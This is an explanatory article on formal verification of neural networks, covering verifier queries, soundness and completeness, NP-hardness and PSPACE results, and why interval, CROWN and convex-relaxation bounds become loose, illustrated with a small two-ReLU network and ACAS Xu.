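# Neural network verification: why it does not scale, and how little it says when a property fails

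## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it answers

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that attempts this proof. It treats the network as a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition with simple nonlinear steps in between, and outputs other numbers, such as scores for the possible labels of an image.

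People want proofs about neural networks because the weights are learned from examples rather than written by hand. Developers train and test a network on finite sets of examples and then, as *DeepSafe* (2017) describes, expect it to do well on inputs outside those sets. Sometimes it fails on them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early verifier of the same name because slight changes to an input can make a network react wrongly, and because large networks are too opaque to check by hand.

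### The query

A query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition P on the outputs. The claim at issue is:

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

Verifiers work on the negation, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out. They search for:

an x in X such that f(x) violates P.

Such an x is a counterexample, or witness. The terms for the result can be confusing because they describe the search for a counterexample. "Satisfiable" (SAT) means that one exists, so the property is violated, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that none exists, so the property holds.

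The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], so X is a square.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It is the most common nonlinearity in the networks that people verify. Property A is the claim that y is at most 2.5 everywhere on the square, and property B is the claim that y is at most 1.5.

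The true maximum of y is 2, so A holds and B fails. The point (1, 0) is enough to refute B, because h1 and h2 both equal 1 there and so y = 2, which takes only a few seconds to check. Proving A requires an argument that covers the whole square.

### Activation patterns and unstable neurons

A ReLU is on (active) when its input is positive and off (inactive) when its input is negative. The activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and off. Wherever the pattern stays constant, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the network is a linear function there.

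The example has two ReLUs and therefore four on/off patterns. Each ReLU switches along one diagonal of the square, x2 = −x1 or x2 = x1, and the two diagonals cut the square into four equal triangles. With both ReLUs on, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1. With only one on, y is just that ReLU's term.

| h1 | h2 | Where | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle, x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2 |
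| on | off | top triangle, x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | bottom triangle, x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | left triangle, x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the three corners of each triangle is enough to find the largest value of y. That value is 2, which y reaches all along the right edge, where x1 = 1. This proves property A by enumeration. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is why Katz and colleagues call the naive version of this approach practical only for very small networks.

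A verifier can often rule out most patterns in advance. A ReLU is unstable over an input set if its input is positive at some points of the set and negative at others. In the example, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 run from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. If the input set is shrunk to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both expressions stay between 0.1 and 1.4. Neither ReLU can then switch off, so only one pattern remains, and y = 2·x1 throughout the set.

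The difficulty of a query depends on the input set and on the network, including how the network computes its function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the network's behaviour. This makes the same property harder to prove. The tool supplied one of the benchmarks for the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on that round.

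### Three answers, two guarantees

A verifier returns "holds" when it finds a proof, "violated" when it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" when it finds neither, including when it runs out of time. The competition awards 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and none for "unknown", and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant by Konstantin Kaulen, shows how the three outcomes arise. It first searches for a counterexample, which would disprove the property, by changing inputs slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for the neurons layer by layer. If the limits on the output are tight enough to prove the property, the program returns "holds"; otherwise it returns "unknown".

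How far to trust a verifier depends on two independent guarantees. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A program that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. A program that tried ten random inputs and reported "holds" if none violated the property would be complete but unsound, because it could miss a violation on an input it did not try.

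SuperSimple's method is sound and incomplete. Incompleteness usually comes from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If one of those impossible outputs violates the property, the result is a false alarm, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a "spurious" counterexample. The crudest bound on the small network, y at most 4, is too loose to prove even property A. Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the query into cases and bounding each one, until it has proved them all or found a real violation. The four-triangle argument is an extreme form of branch and bound and is both sound and complete.

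Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Their definition doesn't specify what it returns for false ones. Soundness, as defined here, concerns only the answer "holds". A wrong "violated" is less worrying because anyone can check it by running the network on the alleged counterexample. The competition relies on this check, so when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reported a violation.

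### Testing and attacks

Testing checks the network only at chosen inputs. How much a passed test suggests about other inputs depends on the size of the region where the property fails, which the tester does not know. For instance, it is false that y in the example never exceeds 1.99, but only about one point in 400 of the square violates this bound. A hundred random tests would all pass about 78 percent of the time.

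An adversarial attack searches more cleverly, typically by following the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. From the point (0.2, 0.1), where y = 2·x1, it moves straight to the right edge and finds a violation of property B. From (−0.5, 0) it cannot move, because y is constant on the left triangle and the gradient there is zero. Attacks that start in this triangle, which covers a quarter of the square, miss the violation, and attacks that start anywhere else find it.

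Real attacks restart from many points and are good at finding counterexamples. Verifiers commonly run one first, as SuperSimple does, but a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. Szász and colleagues observe that an attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no violation is complete in their sense, because it always returns "true" when there is none, but it is not sound. SoundnessBench, another of the competition's benchmarks, includes queries with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that reports "holds" on one of these queries has a bug.

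### Two standard queries

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. It requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input x0. With the usual measure of distance, each coordinate of x0 may change by at most ε. If c is the label at x0, the query is:

for all x with |xᵢ − x0ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, the score of c is at least the score of every other label.

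With ten labels, the property can fail in nine ways, one for each label that might score higher than c. The input set is very large even when each input value can change only slightly. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. One VNN-COMP benchmark allows every number to change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step. Counting only whole steps, the input set around one photograph contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

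Local robustness is a modest property because it covers only the inputs near one image, x0. A network that misclassifies x0 can still be locally robust if it gives the same wrong label to all of those inputs. The property is popular largely because it can be written down precisely, whereas nobody can write down, as a condition on pixels, what makes an image a picture of a cat.

Properties can be more ambitious in aircraft collision avoidance, because the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks, which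 have been a standard benchmark since.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of discrete values of two further quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory.

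The queries resemble requirements an engineer might write. When the intruder is directly ahead and its distance and speed meet stated conditions, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". When the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a faulty input can lie between any two simulated ones. The competition still uses their ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

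### How people write queries down

A verifier normally receives two files. One holds the trained network in ONNX, a common exchange format for models. The other states the property in VNN-LIB, a language that the verification community designed for the purpose. Leaving out an opening line with the version number, property B looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
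  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last line is the negation of property B, so the file describes what counts as a counterexample. The verifier tries to find one or show that none exists.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB appeared in 2026. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version had no formal grammar, so tool builders implemented incompatible variants, and no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted a query correctly. The first version also assumed one network with one input and one output. People worked around this by altering the networks, so the file they verified was no longer the one anyone deployed. For example, the designers of one competition benchmark wanted to compare a network's output with its input, and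 they had to add a connection that copied the input through to the output.

The new version has a grammar, a type system and a mathematical semantics. A query can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values from hidden layers. It can also declare two networks to be copies of each other, which helps with properties that compare a network's behaviour on two inputs. The word "real" in the example, also new, lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers run the network in rounded arithmetic, so whoever writes the query this way accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

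By Roy and colleagues' definition, a solver either reports that the query is unsatisfiable or returns a satisfying assignment, which for a single network means one input.

### Two separate difficulties

The 2017 ACAS Xu results show both of the problems that limit verification. The more familiar one is that proofs take a long time, and longer as networks grow. Under one property, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, to prove this for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. Tools have become much faster since, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query. But these networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, while large language models have billions.

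The other problem is that a verifier explains little when a property fails. A related property is that, in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, each in the form of an example input. The behaviour was acceptable after all, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Someone who knew the system had to supply that explanation, since it describes a whole family of networks and 35 isolated inputs do not contain it.

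Faster verifiers would not help with this. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tool that gains speed by steering its search towards likely counterexamples and stops as soon as it finds one. Given property B, an infinitely fast verifier could still return just the point (1, 0), without indicating that the property fails along the entire right edge of the square.

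## Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Checking every activation pattern, as in the four-triangle proof, is infeasible for large networks, so a verifier needs a faster method. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network means deciding whether some input satisfies a given set of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that this problem is NP-complete, which is strong evidence that no method is fast on every network.

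NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a belief written as P ≠ NP.

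For a verifier, "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the obvious short proof is the counterexample itself. Katz and colleagues used this proof, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed a gap in the argument, which sets no limit on how many digits the real numbers in the input may need. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern as the short proof instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU is linear, and looking for a violating input becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For example, to refute property B, one can supply the pattern "both on" and check that 2·x1 can exceed 1.5 on the right triangle. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing limit on the number of digits.

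The theorem guarantees short proofs only for violations. If every true property of a ReLU network also had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. So it is probably unavoidable in general that one point can refute B while A must be proved over the whole square.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

The proof of the NP-hardness half of the theorem translates 3-SAT formulas into verification queries. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses that must all hold, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so if every formula can be translated into a verification query of similar size, a fast verifier would solve every problem in NP.

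The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A compact version of the translation appears in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which uses one ReLU per clause. Take the clause "p or q or not r". The number of its parts that are true is p + q + (1 − r), and the neuron subtracts this number from 1:

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q)

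| p | q | r | r − p − q | Neuron | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | true |

The neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Without the ReLU, a clause with several true parts would contribute a negative number, which could cancel out the 1 from a false clause. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons, so it is 1 if every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise.

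This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and linear inequalities can only confine them to the range from 0 to 1. If every input is ½, each clause has 1.5 "true parts" and its neuron outputs 0, so every 3-SAT formula would look satisfiable, even a contradictory one. The network therefore also computes, for each input x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x from there on, so within the range it is zero only at 0 and 1. A second output, y2, is the sum of these values. The query is whether some input gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. For the single clause above, (1, 0, 1) does. The input (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives y1 = 0, and (½, ½, ½) fails because it gives y2 = 1.5, even though y1 = 1.

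Katz and colleagues' first version of this step was wrong. To force x close to 0 or 1, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for a tiny ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, including ½, where both terms are zero. Sälzer and Lange corrected the step, as did Katz and colleagues in a later version of their paper.

Networks built this way make useful test cases because their makers know the right answers. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, one for each clause and two for each variable. The benchmark collection NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains 96 such networks, half built from satisfiable formulas and half from contradictory ones. The largest encodes a formula with 144 variables and 864 clauses, so it has 144 inputs and 1,152 hidden units. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe also includes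 such a benchmark, called sat_relu.

### Restricting the network's structure

One might hope that only elaborate networks are hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. Their network computes, in effect:

y = sum of |x − ½| over all inputs − sum of all clause neurons

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. With v variables, y can reach v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause neuron is 0. For the clause "p or q or not r", y is 1.5 at seven corners of the input cube and 0.5 at the eighth, (0, 0, 1). Like property B, the query has a box of inputs, one hidden layer and a threshold on one output.

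The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, and when each ReLU reads only one value. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help, because a verifier can then try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in polynomial time, but this is little use for networks that people want to make larger.

### How many patterns can occur

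The limit of 2ⁿ patterns for n ReLUs is often a large overestimate. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and along a higher-dimensional counterpart if there are more. Geometry limits how many regions these boundaries can create. With N neurons and d inputs, the number of patterns, ignoring points on the boundaries themselves, is at most:

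C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. The small network has N = 2 and d = 2, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the number of triangles. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(x1 − 0.5), raises the limit to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The new boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0.5, which cuts every triangle except the left one, so all seven regions occur. The eighth pattern would need x1 above 0.5 in the left triangle, where x1 is never positive.

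For a fixed number of inputs d, the maximum number of patterns in a layer of N neurons grows roughly like Nᵈ, so adding inputs raises the exponent. A layer of 300 neurons has at most 45,151 patterns with two inputs and about 20 billion with five. With 300 or more inputs, the formula gives the full 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, so this limit does not help for an image network with thousands of inputs.

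Depth weakens the protection, because each layer can divide every region that the previous layers created. In the ACAS Xu networks, one layer of 50 ReLUs allows about 2.4 million activation patterns, and all six layers allow up to about 10³⁸, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to enumerate.

### Few inputs and narrow layers

Many practical networks have few inputs, so a verification method would be valuable even if its running time grew steeply with the number of inputs, d, as long as it grew mildly with the number of neurons, N. The running time might be 2ᵈ times N², for example, instead of Nᵈ. Complexity theorists call a problem that has such a method fixed-parameter tractable. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter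 tractable in d, even for networks with one hidden layer.

The translation from 3-SAT uses one input per variable, so it doesn't show whether verification is still hard for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues started from a graph in which every node has one of k colours, and the problem of finding k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. They built a network with k inputs, one for each colour. Its largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group of nodes exists, and lower by at least 1 if it doesn't. A method that quickly verified networks with few inputs would therefore find small groups of this kind in huge graphs faster than researchers think possible.

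They also analysed the straightforward method, which lists all linear regions layer by layer and solves linear programs on each. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of width N, its running time is about N to the power L·d. This is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the exponent for any algorithm must then grow with the number of inputs at fixed depth, and with the depth at a fixed number of inputs.

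Depth alone can make the problem hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. The proof encodes a true/false assignment to all of a formula's variables as a single base-4 number, with digit 1 for true and digit 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The network reads the digits one at a time and checks the formula's clauses as it goes. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between valid numbers, which the network needs because its output is continuous. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The complexity for two or three neurons per layer is still an open question.

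### Approximate answers

An estimate is often enough. For local robustness, the natural quantity to estimate is the robust radius, the largest ε for which the label stays the same. People can narrow it down with repeated queries, but each query is itself an instance of the hard problem. Katz and colleagues used this method to place the radius for one point on an ACAS Xu network between 0.025 and 0.05.

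Estimating the radius within a fixed factor is also NP-hard, as a small change to Sälzer and Lange's one-output network shows. The argument assumes that each clause has three different variables. If the formula is contradictory, y never exceeds v/2 − 1 on the box, because at each corner some clause neuron is 1, and moving away from the corner reduces the absolute values at least as fast as it reduces that neuron. The change is to add a first layer that clips every input to the range from 0 to 1, and to turn the network into a classifier with two labels, one with score y and the other with the constant score v/2 − ½. If the formula is satisfiable, then starting from the point where every input is ½, changing the inputs by ½ is enough to change the label. If it is contradictory, no change to the inputs changes the label. Any method that estimated the radius within a fixed factor, however large,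 could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT.

Froese and colleagues showed that approximating the largest output of a network within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast method for bounding outputs must therefore give bounds far from the true maximum on some networks.

### Rounded arithmetic

All these results treat the network as a function on exact numbers. Devices with limited resources often run quantized networks, which store values as small integers of perhaps 8 bits and round after each step. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying such networks exactly as they run is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains NP and is probably larger.

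The proof starts from formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every p there is a q such that …". Satisfying such a formula requires specifying how q depends on p, which can take a table of exponential size. The proof can store each table in a single neuron because the network's description gives the neuron's number of bits in binary, so a short description can specify a neuron with exponentially many bits.

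If every number in a quantized network has 8 bits, a counterexample is short and a computer can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP again. For the networks that people deploy, it is therefore doubtful that the theorem helps explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind those for idealized ones, as Henzinger and colleagues propose. Their experiments suggest that the gap comes from engineering instead. On a 6-bit digit classifier, better encodings cut the median solving time from 2,798 seconds to 5, while the complexity class stayed the same.

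### From NP-complete to "does not scale"

Neural network verification is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, every complete verifier is slow on some queries. This doesn't identify those queries or show that trained networks produce them, because the weights in the proofs come from formulas, not training. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely settle formulas from chip design and software checking with hundreds of thousands of variables. NP-completeness is therefore weaker support than it sounds for Sälzer and Lange's view that it is no big surprise that verifiers fail on large networks.

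Even a network that encodes a formula can be an easy case. The contradictory formulas in NeuroCodeBench start from "x and not x". The generator then repeatedly replaces some clause C with the pair "C or z" and "C or not z". Merging the pairs back together proves the contradiction in fewer steps than the formula has clauses, though a verifier that reasons with numerical bounds may miss this proof.

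The ACAS Xu results are far from the worst case. To prove the property about distant, slower intruders on 41 networks, Reluplex split about 37,000 times per network, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ patterns that the geometric limit allows. For a property about an intruder directly ahead that is moving away more slowly, it needed about 570 splits per network. Difficulty also varies greatly on a single network. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove local robustness within a distance of 0.01 from one input, and 14,560 seconds within 0.1 of the same input.

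The choice of method matters just as much. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, with a four-hour limit on each. Gurobi solved the three that didn't require splitting into cases in about a second each, and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the resulting bounds fixed the state of all the others.

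## Why fast bounds become loose

The tighter a verifier's bounds are, the fewer cases it has to split, and with exact output bounds it wouldn't have to split any. The hardness results make it unlikely that any fast method always gives bounds close to the exact ones, but they don't explain where the error comes from in an ordinary network.

Two neurons are enough to make fast bounds loose. In the small example network, the output y has a true maximum of 2, but the standard fast methods give upper bounds of 4 or 3, so none of them can prove Property A, that y is at most 2.5, even though it is true.

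### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons in the layer before. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases b lie between l and u, its outputs lie between:

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ is W with the negative weights set to zero, and W⁻ is W with the positive weights set to zero. The upper limit therefore multiplies each positive weight by the largest value of its input and each negative weight by the smallest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

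In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both range from −2 to 2, so the outputs h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2. Adding these ranges bounds y = h1 + h2 between 0 and 4. But h1 equals 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 equals 2 only at the corner (1, −1), so no single input makes y equal 4.

### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids part of this error by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. It bounds the network's output above and below with two linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers.

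Linear layers cause no error, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. Stable ReLUs cause none either. For an unstable ReLU, whose input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

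The calculation runs backward from the output. In the example it has four steps:

1. Start from y = h1 + h2.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. Both have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ½z + 1, and y ≤ ½z1 + ½z2 + 2. If a ReLU had a negative weight, an upper bound would need its lower line instead.
3. Substitute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Take the largest value on the square, which is 3.

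Intervals miss the cancellation in step 3. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer. The limits l and u of each hidden neuron come from treating that neuron as the output and running the same calculation.

When every neuron is stable, CROWN is exact, but intervals may still be loose. On the smaller input set with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, CROWN gives the true maximum of 2. Intervals give 2.8, because each ReLU can separately reach 1.4.

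CROWN is also fast. Zhang and colleagues used it to compute guarantees for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It certified robustness within distances up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did, an earlier method that requires both lines to have the same slope.

### Optimized slopes

CROWN sets the slopes α by a rule of thumb. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents alpha-CROWN, which improves the slopes step by step using gradient ascent, much as networks are trained. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier remains sound whenever the search stops.

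To see what it gains, take the claim that y is at least x1 everywhere on the square, which is true. Using the lower lines, CROWN's calculation gives:

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

If each slope is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1 and the proof fails. If both slopes are ½, the right-hand side is zero everywhere and the proof succeeds.

The search does not help with property A, because an upper bound on y uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. Alpha-CROWN therefore also returns an upper bound of 3.

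### What the separate bounds leave out

The missing information is that h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output can be rewritten as:

y = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

Each absolute value can reach 2. A method that bounds them separately must allow their sum to reach 4, which gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y ≤ 3. But |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is always twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so the sum never exceeds 2. This gives y ≤ x1 + 1, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

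Choosing better lines would not fix this. The tightest convex set around the graph of a single ReLU is a triangle, defined here by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ ½z + 1. (A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) A linear program that uses all three inequalities for both neurons still returns 3. At the input (1, 0), for example, it allows h1 = h2 = 1.5, although the true value of both is 1.

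| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves property A? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | no |
| CROWN | 3 | no |
| Alpha-CROWN | 3 | no |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 | no |
| Joint constraint on h1 and h2 | 2 | yes |
| True maximum | 2 | |

How much the slack matters depends on the property. If the property had been that y is at most 3.5, CROWN would have proved it immediately.

### The convex relaxation barrier

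*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much of this error better algorithms could remove. It shows that a large family of fast verifiers, including CROWN, relaxes each nonlinear step separately, and that none of them can beat the tightest relaxation of this kind, a limit it calls the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, this barrier is the result of the linear program with triangles, provided that the limits l and u of every neuron are also the best that this method can compute.

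Reaching the barrier takes a lot of computation because it requires solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using over 22 years of processor time. They compared the resulting estimates of robust error with those from a fast method, an attack, and an exact solver with a time limit of an hour. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that a change of at most ε per pixel can make it misclassify. Its true value lies between the lower bound from an attack and the upper bound from a relaxation.

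The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection:

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best separate relaxation | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| for provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

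For the normally trained network, the best separate relaxation left 26.41 percent of the images uncertified, although at most 13.48 percent were vulnerable. So about 13 percent of the images were robust, but no method in the family could certify them. The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the network had been trained to suit such bounds.

A smaller experiment estimated how far an image must change before its predicted label changes. For most of the MNIST networks, the relaxations could certify between a fifth and two thirds of the distance at which the attack succeeded. The experiment used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap could exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would also have worked, though the attack distances in the table are close to the exact solver's lower bound.

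The barrier still applies to methods that fit its definition. Xu and colleagues report that alpha-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program, because it adjusts the limits of hidden neurons along with the final bound, whereas the linear program takes those limits as given. Alpha-CROWN is still subject to the barrier, since Salman and colleagues' linear program already uses the tightest limits for every neuron. After 2019, verifiers stopped relying only on separate relaxations. The most successful tools combine them with case splitting, and others add constraints that link neurons.

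### Relaxing neurons together

The joint constraint in the example comes from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, whose demonstration network has the same two hidden neurons. Its property is, in effect, that h1 + 2·h2 is at most 4. Separate triangles give 5, and adding one inequality proves the property:

2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2

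The k-ReLU method takes k unstable neurons at a time and bounds some of their sums and differences, such as z1 + z2. For each of the 2ᵏ on/off patterns of the group, it finds the possible values. Then it computes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all of them. The computation required grows so steeply with k that kPoly, the verifier that uses this method, computes hulls directly only for groups of two or three. It assembles constraints for larger groups from those of smaller ones.

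On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around all possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were relaxed separately, 5.1 × 10⁷ when they were relaxed in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ when they were relaxed in triples. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so the billionfold reduction from separate relaxations to triples made each output range about eight times narrower on average. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), k-ReLU, which relaxes neurons jointly, certified 506 input regions on one network where RefineZono, which relaxes them separately, certified 316.

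A layer with hundreds of unstable neurons has far more possible groups than a verifier can process. kPoly favours neurons with large triangles because they have the most slack to remove. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) points out that such choices are empirical and may suit one layer but not another. It also notes that some groups are redundant because other groups' constraints already imply theirs.

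*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) gets past the barrier in another way. It still treats each neuron separately, but relates it to its individual inputs instead of only to their sum z. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which proves property A without any joint constraint.

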